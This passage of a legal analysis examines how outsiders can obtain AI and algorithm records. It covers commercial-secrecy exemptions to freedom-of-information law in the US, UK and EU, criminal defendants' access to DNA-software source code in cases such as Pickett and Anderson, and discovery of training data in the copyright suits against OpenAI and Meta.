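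The judgment is not binding outside Spain, but Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* announces a full English translation of it.

### If the system were a trained model from a vendor

Source code was the right thing to request in the BOSCO case because it contained the whole decision rule. The Tribunal Supremo described an algorithm as a chain of pre-set instructions and source code as the translation of those instructions into a programming language. This description fits BOSCO well but leaves out most of what matters in a trained model.

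If the ministry had instead bought a model trained on past applications, a request for its source code might have produced the training code but no model file, as the Rotterdam reporters' first request did. Even with the weights, Civio could not have done the check it had in mind, because the model would contain no written rule to compare with the regulation. An auditor would have to run the model on many applications and see whether it gave the results the law required.

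The court's reasoning still offers some support for a request that names the weights. Spanish law defines public information as content or documents in any format that a public body holds and has produced or acquired in its work. The ministry first argued that this definition excluded software, but nobody disputed its inclusion by the time of the Supreme Court hearing. The word "acquired" should also cover a purchased model if the agency has a copy. The court also said that the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters its designers chose. In a trained model, much of the reasoning lies in weights that nobody chose directly. If the public needs to see the reasons, it is hard to justify exempting the weights merely because a computer set them.

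The vendor's ownership would be a bigger obstacle. The court discounted the copyright objection because the state had written BOSCO for public purposes, and a company that sells its model to many customers could reasonably say it needs the protection. It could also rely on the law's separate exception for commercial interests. Juzgado Central de lo Contencioso-Administrativo nº 8 recorded that Civio itself had argued early in the case that the intellectual-property exception might apply to code owned by a third party, but never to code owned by the state.

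## Commercial-secrecy exemptions and government records on frontier models

The Spanish government wrote BOSCO itself and had a copy to hand over, but frontier models are developed by private companies. Freedom-of-information law covers only records that a public body holds or controls, and it usually lets that body withhold commercial secrets a company has shared with it.

### Records that governments hold

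American courts strictly apply the rule that freedom of information (FOI) law covers only records the government holds. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study. The government had a right to obtain the data from the private researchers but had never exercised it, so the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records. By the same reasoning, a model's weights would not fall under FOI law until an agency obtained them, even if it had the legal power to demand them. The British Freedom of Information Act goes slightly further and covers information that someone else holds on an authority's behalf. The EU's rules cover documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession.

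The records most useful to an auditor of frontier models come from government testing. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Because developers can provide access through their own servers, CAISI may not hold any weights, but it should hold test results, correspondence and the agreements.

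Little of this reaches the public. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, NIST (2025) referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the resulting improvements. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

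The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which answers FOI requests for it. In 2025 the department published broad memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which contain no test results. In March 2025 it also released the technology secretary's ChatGPT records to New Scientist. FOI requests can therefore obtain output logs when the user is a public official, although the logs cover only that person's use of the model. No tribunal appears to have ruled on a request for one of the institute's unpublished evaluation reports.

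### Exemption 4 before and after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and a wider category of privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person. Agencies mostly rely on the wider category because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., defines trade secrets narrowly in cases under the Act, as secrets used in making a product. A company counts as a person and courts read "commercial" broadly, so most disputes are about whether the information is confidential.

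For decades, whether commercial information counted as confidential depended on the likely effects of disclosing it. In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington held that information was confidential if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In *Critical Mass* (1992), the same court relaxed the test for information that companies submit voluntarily, protecting anything the company would not customarily make public.

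The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in food stamps. The trial judge found that any harm to the stores would not be substantial and ordered the release. The department decided not to appeal, but a grocers' trade association joined the case and appealed in its place, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020). The association lost in the appeals court but won 6–3 in the Supreme Court.

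Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gave it to the government "under an assurance of privacy", according to the ruling quoted in the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*. The words "at least" leave open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, writing for the three justices who partly dissented, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

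The ruling made less difference to frontier model developers than to grocery stores, because CAISI's testing is voluntary and so the 1992 rule would already have protected most of what developers hand over. A testing agreement can also give the assurance of privacy in writing before anyone requests the records.

There is a reasonable argument for this protection. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the wider exemption could make some companies more willing to share information, which matters when a developer can decline to be tested, as Anthropic did in Britain. But the argument is stronger for withholding a developer's technical details than for withholding the government's conclusions about whether a model is safe.

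### Foreseeable harm and lawsuits by companies

A 2016 amendment had already restored part of the harm test as a separate requirement. An agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The amendment did not apply to the Argus Leader's request, which dated from 2011.

Judges have disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a federal judge in California held that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. Any release destroys confidentiality, so on this view the amendment adds nothing. Weeks later, another judge in the same district required the Labor Department to explain how disclosure would hurt the companies' business. The federal appeals court in New York also looked to the company's commercial or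 financial interests in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), although the drug company showed enough harm to keep its records secret.

The New York court's reading is more convincing, because Congress would hardly have created a requirement that every agency meets automatically. Under this reading, an agency would have to explain how a competitor could profit from, for example, a two-year-old test score. However, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, so an agency can argue that the Act prohibits the release and that it therefore need not show harm.

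If an agency decides to release a company's records, the company can also sue in federal court to block the release, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA case. Under a 1987 executive order, the agency must generally warn the company before releasing information that could cause it substantial competitive harm, and consider its objections. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that FOIA gives companies no right to block a release, but that they can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. A requester who has persuaded the agency may still have to wait for the company's case to end.

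### When the public interest can override secrecy

Exemption 4 contains no public-interest test, so evidence that a model is dangerous does not defeat a valid claim of confidentiality, though it may help a requester argue for faster processing.

An Australian case shows why such a test matters. In 2013 Michael Cordover asked the Australian Electoral Commission for the source code of EasyCount, the software it used to count Senate votes. Senate votes pass between candidates according to each voter's preferences, so an outsider cannot easily check the count by hand. The commission refused. It also used EasyCount in elections it ran for paying clients, and in *Cordover v. Australian Electoral Commission* (2015) the Administrative Appeals Tribunal accepted that the code was a trade secret. Section 47 of Australia's FOI Act exempts trade secrets regardless of the public interest, so the public's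 interest in checking a national election could not change the result.

In the BOSCO case, by contrast, the Spanish court had to weigh that kind of interest against the state's copyright. The Australian Parliament eventually dealt with part of the problem through a 2021 law that required a security assessment of the Senate counting system and checks of sampled ballot papers against their electronic records.

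British law has two commercial exemptions, which treat the public interest differently. Section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests. Even when it applies, the authority must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

Section 41 exempts information that an authority obtained from someone else and could not disclose without an actionable breach of confidence. The Act's balancing test does not apply, but a public interest in disclosure can be a defence to a breach of confidence claim, so the authority must consider whether that defence would succeed. It must start from the assumption that confidences should be kept.

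Section 41 would probably not cover a whole testing agreement. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a tribunal held that the council had not "obtained" its contract with Ryanair from the airline, because the two had agreed it jointly. The same reasoning should apply to an agreement between the AI Security Institute and a developer, except for any technical information the developer supplied for it.

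The EU's Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by EU institutions. Article 4(2) makes exceptions to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. An overriding public interest in disclosure defeats both exceptions, but the requester has to show one, and EU courts have rejected general appeals to transparency. No public interest in disclosure can override the exception for public security.

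Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission and others who apply the Act to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain in their work. They must do so "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001. The better reading is that the Commission must apply the two together, treating Article 78 as a strong reason to protect particular secrets rather than a complete ban on releasing a developer's documents.

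A drug-regulation case supports this reading. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report it had submitted to get a drug approved. The Court of Justice held that the agency did not have to presume that the whole report was confidential. The company had to explain how disclosing particular passages would harm it, and had not done so. But the court has accepted a general presumption of confidentiality for some investigation files, including those in merger and state-aid cases. The Commission could seek the same treatment for an AI Act investigation.

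### The lawsuit over the US testing framework

The most direct attempt to use FOI law on frontier models in 2026 concerned the rules for government testing. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Officials finished the framework by August and briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on it, but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes industry worries that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

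On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy sent requests to four federal bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in the White House. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It also asked for the participants, terms and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

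Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It had to show that ONCD was an agency, since the Act does not cover White House staff who only advise the president, and it pointed out that ONCD had proposed its own FOI regulations. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group also said it was not seeking classified benchmarks and thresholds. It argued that ordinary FOI timetables would make the records useless, because developers released new models every few weeks or months and the government applied the hidden rules to each one. The concern about delay was realistic. The backlog of federal requests had reached a record high, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

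The government responded quickly to the lawsuit, releasing 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was redacted, apart from the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement struck in September.

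A court can require the government to justify such a refusal in a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the contents of this one:

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privileged government communications) |
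| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential commercial information) |

The government did not claim commercial secrecy for the framework itself, and some of the grounds it did claim look doubtful. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, yet a White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. An agency can classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document, with a senior official personally taking part or directing the work. Exemption 5 mainly protects advice and discussion within the government, so it seems unlikely to cover a finished set of rules that officials had already gone through with companies.

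The claim under Exemption 4 is stronger, though perhaps too broad. The government said it had drawn the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, and a developer's customer list is a classic commercial secret. But the government itself decided which customers to approve, and ONCD claimed it could not separate even one releasable passage from the 46 pages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of early November.

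### A request for a pre-release evaluation report

Suppose an outside auditor requests a government body's report on its tests of an unreleased model. The report contains the body's own scores, the developer's description of how the model works, and prompts that defeated the model's safeguards. The developer took part voluntarily and received a promise of confidentiality.

In the United States, anyone could send the request to NIST. The report would be an agency record because CAISI wrote it. The developer's technical description would almost certainly meet the *Argus Leader* test. The scores are harder to withhold under Exemption 4, because the exemption covers only information "obtained from a person" and the government produced the scores itself. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. HHS* (1999), a federal judge refused to apply the exemption to a government audit for this reason. The developer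 could reply that the scores reveal the abilities of a secret product, but that argument would be much weaker once the product was on sale.

NIST would also have to show foreseeable harm from releasing the exempt parts and disclose whatever it could reasonably separate from them. It would probably withhold the prompts, and perhaps much else, on national security grounds if the tests concerned weapons or cyberattacks. If it decided to release the scores, the developer could bring a reverse-FOIA case to block disclosure.

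In Britain, anyone could ask the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for an AI Security Institute report on a model under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 41 might protect the developer's description of the model but not the institute's own test scores. To withhold the scores under section 43, the department would need to show that releasing them would be likely to harm commercial interests, and then weigh the public interest. The auditor's case would be strongest if the public was already using the model and the report recorded a serious fault that the developer had not disclosed.

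The national security exemption in section 24 also has a public-interest test. But section 23 absolutely exempts information that came from or relates to the intelligence agencies, some of which may well have helped with the tests. If CAISI had supplied part of the report in confidence, the department could also invoke the international relations exemption. The auditor could complain to the ICO and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, a process that took Hurfurt almost four years.

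An auditor who was an EU citizen or resident could ask the Commission for the report if the Commission had it. The Commission might have received one from the developer or produced one under its AI Act powers. A report submitted by the developer would resemble the one in *PTC Therapeutics*, so the developer should have to identify the passages whose disclosure would harm it. A report in an open investigation file would be much harder to get, because the Commission could argue that any disclosure would undermine the investigation. If the Commission agreed to release the report, the developer could challenge that decision in the EU's General Court.

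In all three places, the auditor could generally publish findings based on any records released, although copyright might prevent them from reproducing the whole report. The auditor would have the best chance of obtaining records by requesting the scores and test methods separately, after the model's release, and leaving out the developer's technical description and the working attack prompts. They would then learn what the government had found, but could not rerun the tests on the version it had examined.

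## Source code review by defendants in criminal cases

A criminal defendant can sometimes see a private company's source code even if no public body has a copy. Freedom-of-information law treats requesters more or less alike, but some American courts have given great weight to the fact that a defendant may go to prison partly because of what a program calculated.

Defendants usually combine several arguments for access to source code. One relies on the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which includes a fair trial and a meaningful chance to present a complete defence. Another relies on the Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses. Nobody can cross-examine a program, so defendants say they need its code to question the expert who relies on it. The digital-rights group EFF made both arguments in a Pennsylvania case about DNA software.

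The judge must also check that expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. Some states apply the Frye test, which requires a method to be generally accepted in its scientific field. Federal courts apply the Daubert test, under which judges also consider testing, error rates, peer review and standards. A judge can exclude evidence that fails the test, so prosecutors have a reason to press a reluctant company to cooperate.

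### What TrueAllele calculates

The Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court considered these arguments at length in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). In April 2017, two gunmen fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Pickett and another man nearby, and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had run. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask but did not work on the samples from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele also linked him to the revolver.

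Forensic DNA analysis looks at particular places on the chromosomes, called loci. At each locus a person has up to two variants, one from each parent. When several people have touched an object, their variants overlap, and in a very small sample some may be missing and stray ones may appear. TrueAllele uses a statistical model of these effects to work out which combinations of people's DNA could have produced the sample. It then compares the results with the suspect's DNA and reports a likelihood ratio:

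LR = P(data | the suspect contributed) / P(data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a random person did, not that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1. A technician can check a breathalyser reading against a blood test, but there is no true value to check the ratio against.

### The company's inspection terms

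Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days about TrueAllele's reliability. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, which has about 170,000 lines. Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through it. Cybergenetics first offered an inspection on these terms:

- The company would choose the time and place, supervise the visit and film it.
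- The expert could read the code on a stand-alone computer but take only handwritten notes, and would have to give the notes to the company.
- The expert would owe $1 million automatically for a breach.
- Nobody with a commercial, research or employment interest in competing software could be the expert.

The company later gave up its claim to the notes, and prosecutors offered to hold the inspection at their own office. But the $1 million penalty and the handwriting rule remained, and the prosecution also wanted the defence to buy $3 million of liability insurance.

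The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, was a systems engineer who had reviewed two similar programs. He objected that he would be unable to run the code, record his inspection properly, or email biologists and statisticians whose help he needed. He also doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability. The defence proposed a protective order that kept the code confidential and excluded competitors but let Adams take screenshots and copy relevant lines into his report. The trial judge refused access in June 2020, noting that the prosecution was already willing to let an expert view the code and take notes.

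### The test for access in *Pickett*

The Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. It held that a defendant who shows a particularised need is entitled to the code of novel DNA software when a prosecution expert relies on it. The trial judge should consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from experts
2. how specific the request is
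3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
4. anything else unusual about the case

The entitlement also covers records of the program's design, testing, bugs and changes. The court left the exact terms of the protective order to the trial judge but criticized the company's terms. It knew of no case that had imposed such a rigid financial penalty for disclosing code. It also reasoned that if the program would take eight years to read, as Perlin estimated, inspecting it with pen and paper was impractical. The Northern District of California's model order for patent cases has no such financial penalty and lets reviewers print parts of the code. Companies accept orders of this kind when they sue each other, and the parties to the OpenAI lawsuits have their own inspection protocols.

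Within two weeks, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). Ten days later, a federal judge in Pittsburgh followed *Pickett* in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021) and ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code under a protective order. Both defence teams were surprised to be offered only a read-only iPad, but then won an electronic copy they could run, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). *Ellis* ended in a guilty plea, so no appeal court reviewed the order.

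### What a review of New York's software found

The *Pickett* judges relied heavily on the history of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner's office had developed in-house. The office used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017, according to ProPublica, and had persuaded earlier judges to keep the code secret. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered disclosure of the code in *United States v. Johnson*. She ruled that it was relevant and admissible at least at a hearing on the evidence's reliability, and issued a protective order, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*.

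Adams reviewed the code for the defence and found a function that dropped a locus's data from the calculation, without telling the user, if certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The function contradicted the method that the laboratory had described in testimony and publications, according to Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*. Computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews told the *Pickett* court that the function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

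After the disclosure, the medical examiner's office announced that it would phase out FST, which it replaced with STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. The timing alone does not prove that Adams's review was the reason.

The public still could not see the code, so ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the protective order, arguing that disclosure was in the public interest. She lifted it in October 2017, and ProPublica then published the code on GitHub, as described in its article *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. Two affidavits from defence experts also became available without their earlier redactions. It probably helped that a public laboratory had written FST and was abandoning it. A company that still sold its program would have a stronger objection to publication.

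### Courts that refused access

Most courts have sided with Cybergenetics. By the time of *Pickett*, 18 had refused to allow an independent review of TrueAllele's code.

One of the most influential refusals concerned Martell Chubbs, whom California prosecutors charged with a 1977 murder. A laboratory had found that his DNA matched a profile shared by about one in 10,000 African Americans. TrueAllele then reported a match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than coincidence. Chubbs wanted the source code to challenge the TrueAllele figure. The trial judge ordered its disclosure under a protective order, and excluded the TrueAllele evidence when prosecutors would not hand over the code.

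In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order. California law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". The court required Chubbs to show specifically why the code was relevant and necessary. His expert had called access the only satisfactory way to check the result, but had not explained how he would use the code. The court also held that the right to confront witnesses did not entitle Chubbs to privileged material before trial. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016.

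In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence before Wisconsin's Supreme Court because the sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether someone will reoffend. He argued that he could not dispute the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. The court found no violation of due process, since he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It required future sentencing reports to include a warning to judges about the secrecy and other limits of COMPAS. Checking the inputs was a weak substitute for access to the method, because a program can weigh correct inputs badly.

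The newest appellate ruling, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), also went against a defendant. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that TrueAllele was reliable enough for use at trial and that Anderson did not need its code. He already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and a chance to run the program on about 27,000 DNA profiles.

| Case | Software | Access to code or method | Main reason |
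|---|---|---|---|
| *Chubbs*, 2015 | TrueAllele | Refused | The defence had not shown how the code would help |
| *Loomis*, 2016 | COMPAS | None | Loomis could check the inputs, and the score did not decide the sentence |
| *Johnson*, 2016 | FST | Granted | The code was relevant to the reliability hearing |
| *Pickett*, 2021 | TrueAllele | Granted | The judge could not assess the software properly without a review |
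| *Ellis*, 2021 | TrueAllele | Granted | The DNA evidence was central, and *Pickett* was persuasive |
| *Anderson*, 2026 | TrueAllele | Refused | The defence could test the software without the code |

### Why the courts disagreed

The difference between *Chubbs* and *Pickett* comes more from the evidence than from the wording of the law, since New Jersey's trade-secret privilege has almost the same exception for injustice as California's. In *Pickett*, Adams submitted a 24-page declaration about what he would examine and why, and he could point to faults he had found in FST. Chubbs's lawyers had to argue before anyone had reviewed FST's code. Asking a defendant to show what secret code would reveal is somewhat circular, but Adams's declaration shows that an expert can at least explain how a review would work.

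The courts also disagreed about which scientists had to accept the software. The New Jersey judges thought computer science was one of the relevant fields, and nobody from that field had independently checked TrueAllele's code. The Third Circuit counted only forensic DNA specialists. In *State v. Olenowski* (2023), New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted a *Daubert*-based test for criminal cases, which may make it easier for prosecutors there to rely on the Third Circuit's reasoning.

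*Anderson* may be a narrow decision. The Third Circuit said that *Daubert* was not a way to obtain evidence, and pointed to prosecutors' separate duties to disclose what they have. Those duties do not help much when only the vendor has the code. But Ellis had subpoenaed Cybergenetics, and the Third Circuit noted that it had never had the chance to review the order in his case. A defendant who can show a specific need might still succeed with a subpoena.

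### Wexler's case against the privilege

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. She considers it unnecessary because the ordinary rules on evidence and subpoenas already let judges reject irrelevant or excessive requests. With the privilege, the defendant has to meet a further burden without having seen the material.

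Wexler also argued that protective orders address companies' legitimate concern that a competitor might get the code. Defendants and their experts are rarely competitors. The privilege grew out of commercial disputes, and she thought extending it to criminal trials would invite companies to exaggerate their claims and would put their property ahead of a defendant's liberty.

Her argument about protective orders is persuasive, though it depends on vendors complying with them. Ram's *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018) describes another California case in which Perlin refused to provide the code even after the defence offered to sign a protective order. By 2022 Cybergenetics said it had provided TrueAllele's code to defendants under suitable orders, which weakens the claim that any disclosure would ruin the company.

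### Validation studies and code review

The vendors' main reply is that a code review would not show whether a program works. Perlin (2022) argued in *Innovation and Transparency for Reliable Forensic Software* that scientists establish reliability by testing software on data, and called demands for source code a "gambit" to suppress good evidence. In a validation study, a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and count how often the program misses a contributor or wrongly includes someone else. TrueAllele had been through 42 such studies by 2022, and a 2014 study with Virginia's forensic laboratory put its false-positive rate at 0.005 percent.

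In a joint declaration to the *Ellis* court, Adams and Matthews (2021) distinguished laboratory validation from software verification, which checks whether code does what its designers specified. The *Pickett* judges had similar concerns. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies available to them and had advised on the other. The technology-policy group Upturn also pointed out that the software version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

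The record of other programs supports both sides. FST had been through validation studies, but its hidden function became known only when Adams read the code. STRmix is a weaker example because the *Pickett* court first credits disclosure of STRmix's code with revealing errors, but later acknowledges that testing had already found them. STRmix (2021) publicly disputed what several briefs in the case had said about its software.

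Testing is good at finding people whom a program wrongly links to a sample, but much worse at checking the size of the number a jury hears. In *Anderson*, TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion, and Perlin estimated an error rate of one in 146 trillion, which is too small to confirm by counting mistakes in experiments. Cybergenetics also ran five other programs on the same data. The Third Circuit called their results similar to TrueAllele's, but Perlin's Forensic Magazine column, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, gives figures from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All five programs linked Anderson to the gun, and Perlin considers the two with results in the trillions the most powerful. Still, jurors might feel much less certain if they heard 1,710 instead of 11.5 trillion.

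An expert would learn most from a copy of the code that they could both read and run. They could then look for a hidden function like the one in FST and measure how much it changed the results.

### The proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence

The Daubert test comes from Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses. A party might try to avoid it by offering a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would hold that output to the same reliability requirements, with an exception for "basic scientific instruments", according to Law360.

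Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, with the Justice Department dissenting, and that the public could comment until February 2026. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to hold a small conference on the draft in autumn 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

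The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, saying the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics worried that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the current rules already allow this, as reported in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

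The rule would require the party offering the output to prove that it was reliable, but it would not give defendants a right to see the code. It would also have made no difference in *Pickett* or *Anderson*, because Perlin testified as an expert in both cases.

### When an auditor can use this route

An outside auditor cannot start this process alone. A review happens only if prosecutors rely on the system's output and the defendant persuades a judge that an examination is necessary. New Jersey has relaxed the first requirement slightly. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the Appellate Division granted a defendant information about facial-recognition software that police had used only to produce a lead. A defendant in a similar case should ask for the model's weights as well as its source code.

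Guilty pleas often end these cases before a court can rule on what an expert found. A protective order can also keep the findings from later defendants. Anderson hired an expert who had reviewed TrueAllele's code in *Ellis*, and the Third Circuit held it against Anderson that the expert identified no specific fault from that review. The court added that Anderson's lawyers could have sought relief from the *Ellis* order to present any fault the expert had found. The public may never learn of a fault found under such an order unless someone asks the court to lift it, as ProPublica did.

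## Training data, code and chat logs in the lawsuits against OpenAI

Authors and news organisations are suing OpenAI for copying their work to train the models behind ChatGPT. Judges have given them access to training data and source code, and have ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 100 million of its users' conversations. The plaintiffs cannot use the constitutional arguments that helped some criminal defendants see source code, because losing a copyright case does not lead to prison. They have still gained more access to a frontier developer's internal material than anyone in the earlier cases.

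### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the limits of discovery in American federal courts. A party may obtain any nonprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Relevance depends on what the lawsuit is about, so a plaintiff may be entitled to a record in one case and not in another. To judge proportionality, a court considers:

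- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

Several of these factors favour people who sue AI companies, because the company has the information and the money. Companies usually object to the burden of producing the material instead. The plaintiff first sends a written request. If the company objects, the two sides' lawyers must try to resolve the dispute before the plaintiff asks a judge to compel production.

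Plaintiffs can fail on either part of the test, relevance or proportionality. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, artists accused the image-generator company Midjourney of copying pictures in the LAION datasets. The court reasoned that Midjourney's other datasets were not relevant, because the complaint did not mention them and discovery is not a "fishing expedition" for new claims. When Encyclopaedia Britannica sued the AI search company Perplexity, it asked for ten months of one kind of data and got six on proportionality grounds, according to ACEDS's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now*.

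### The training dataset in *Tremblay*

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California case, writers claimed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on their books. OpenAI had already given them two datasets that allegedly contained pirated copies. They also wanted the whole English Colang dataset, but OpenAI offered only the documents in it of 20,000 words or more. The writers replied that this would not identify every infringement.

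On 27 January 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset in its original format. It also sealed the dataset's size and technical specifications and told the parties to agree on stronger protection against hackers, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Two weeks earlier, the Northern District of California (2025) had denied some other requests from the authors suing OpenAI because it found OpenAI's existing offer "sufficient and proportional".

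That month, the authors had to cancel a search of one OpenAI dataset for just one of their books because it was going to take more than six hours, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. At that speed, searching for 1,000 books one after another would take more than eight months, so access may be of little use without good search tools. Nobody can read a training dataset the way a patient expert can read the important parts of a program. Sterne Kessler points out that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), while its Facebook app had about 100 million lines of code.

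The firm suggests a developer could instead supply an index of the works in a dataset, or a list of hashes, which are short codes calculated from each file. This would be much faster, but an ordinary hash changes if a single character in the file changes, so an auditor could use hashes to find an exact copy of a test the model was not supposed to have seen, but not a lightly edited one.

### What the *Kadrey* court allowed

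In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another group of authors asked for the datasets Meta had used to fine-tune its Llama models, which means training them further after the main training run. The datasets were relevant if they contained additional copies of the authors' books and probably irrelevant otherwise, but the authors could not know which without seeing them.

The Northern District of California required the plaintiffs suing Meta to show only that the search was "a worthwhile endeavor" under Rule 26, not to prove their case in advance. They had enough evidence that Meta had used copyrighted works to create the fine-tuning data. This test is easier to meet than the one Chubbs failed in his murder case, where the court wanted to know exactly how his expert would use the code.

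But the judge did not make Meta produce the raw data from which it had made those datasets. The raw data were "massive" compared with what Meta had used, and the judge decided that the authors did not need them because Meta had supplied enough information about its process. This seems reasonable for a copyright claim, which depends on what Meta copied into training. But an auditor investigating whether the company's filters had removed a dangerous subject or a minority dialect would need to compare the data before and after filtering.

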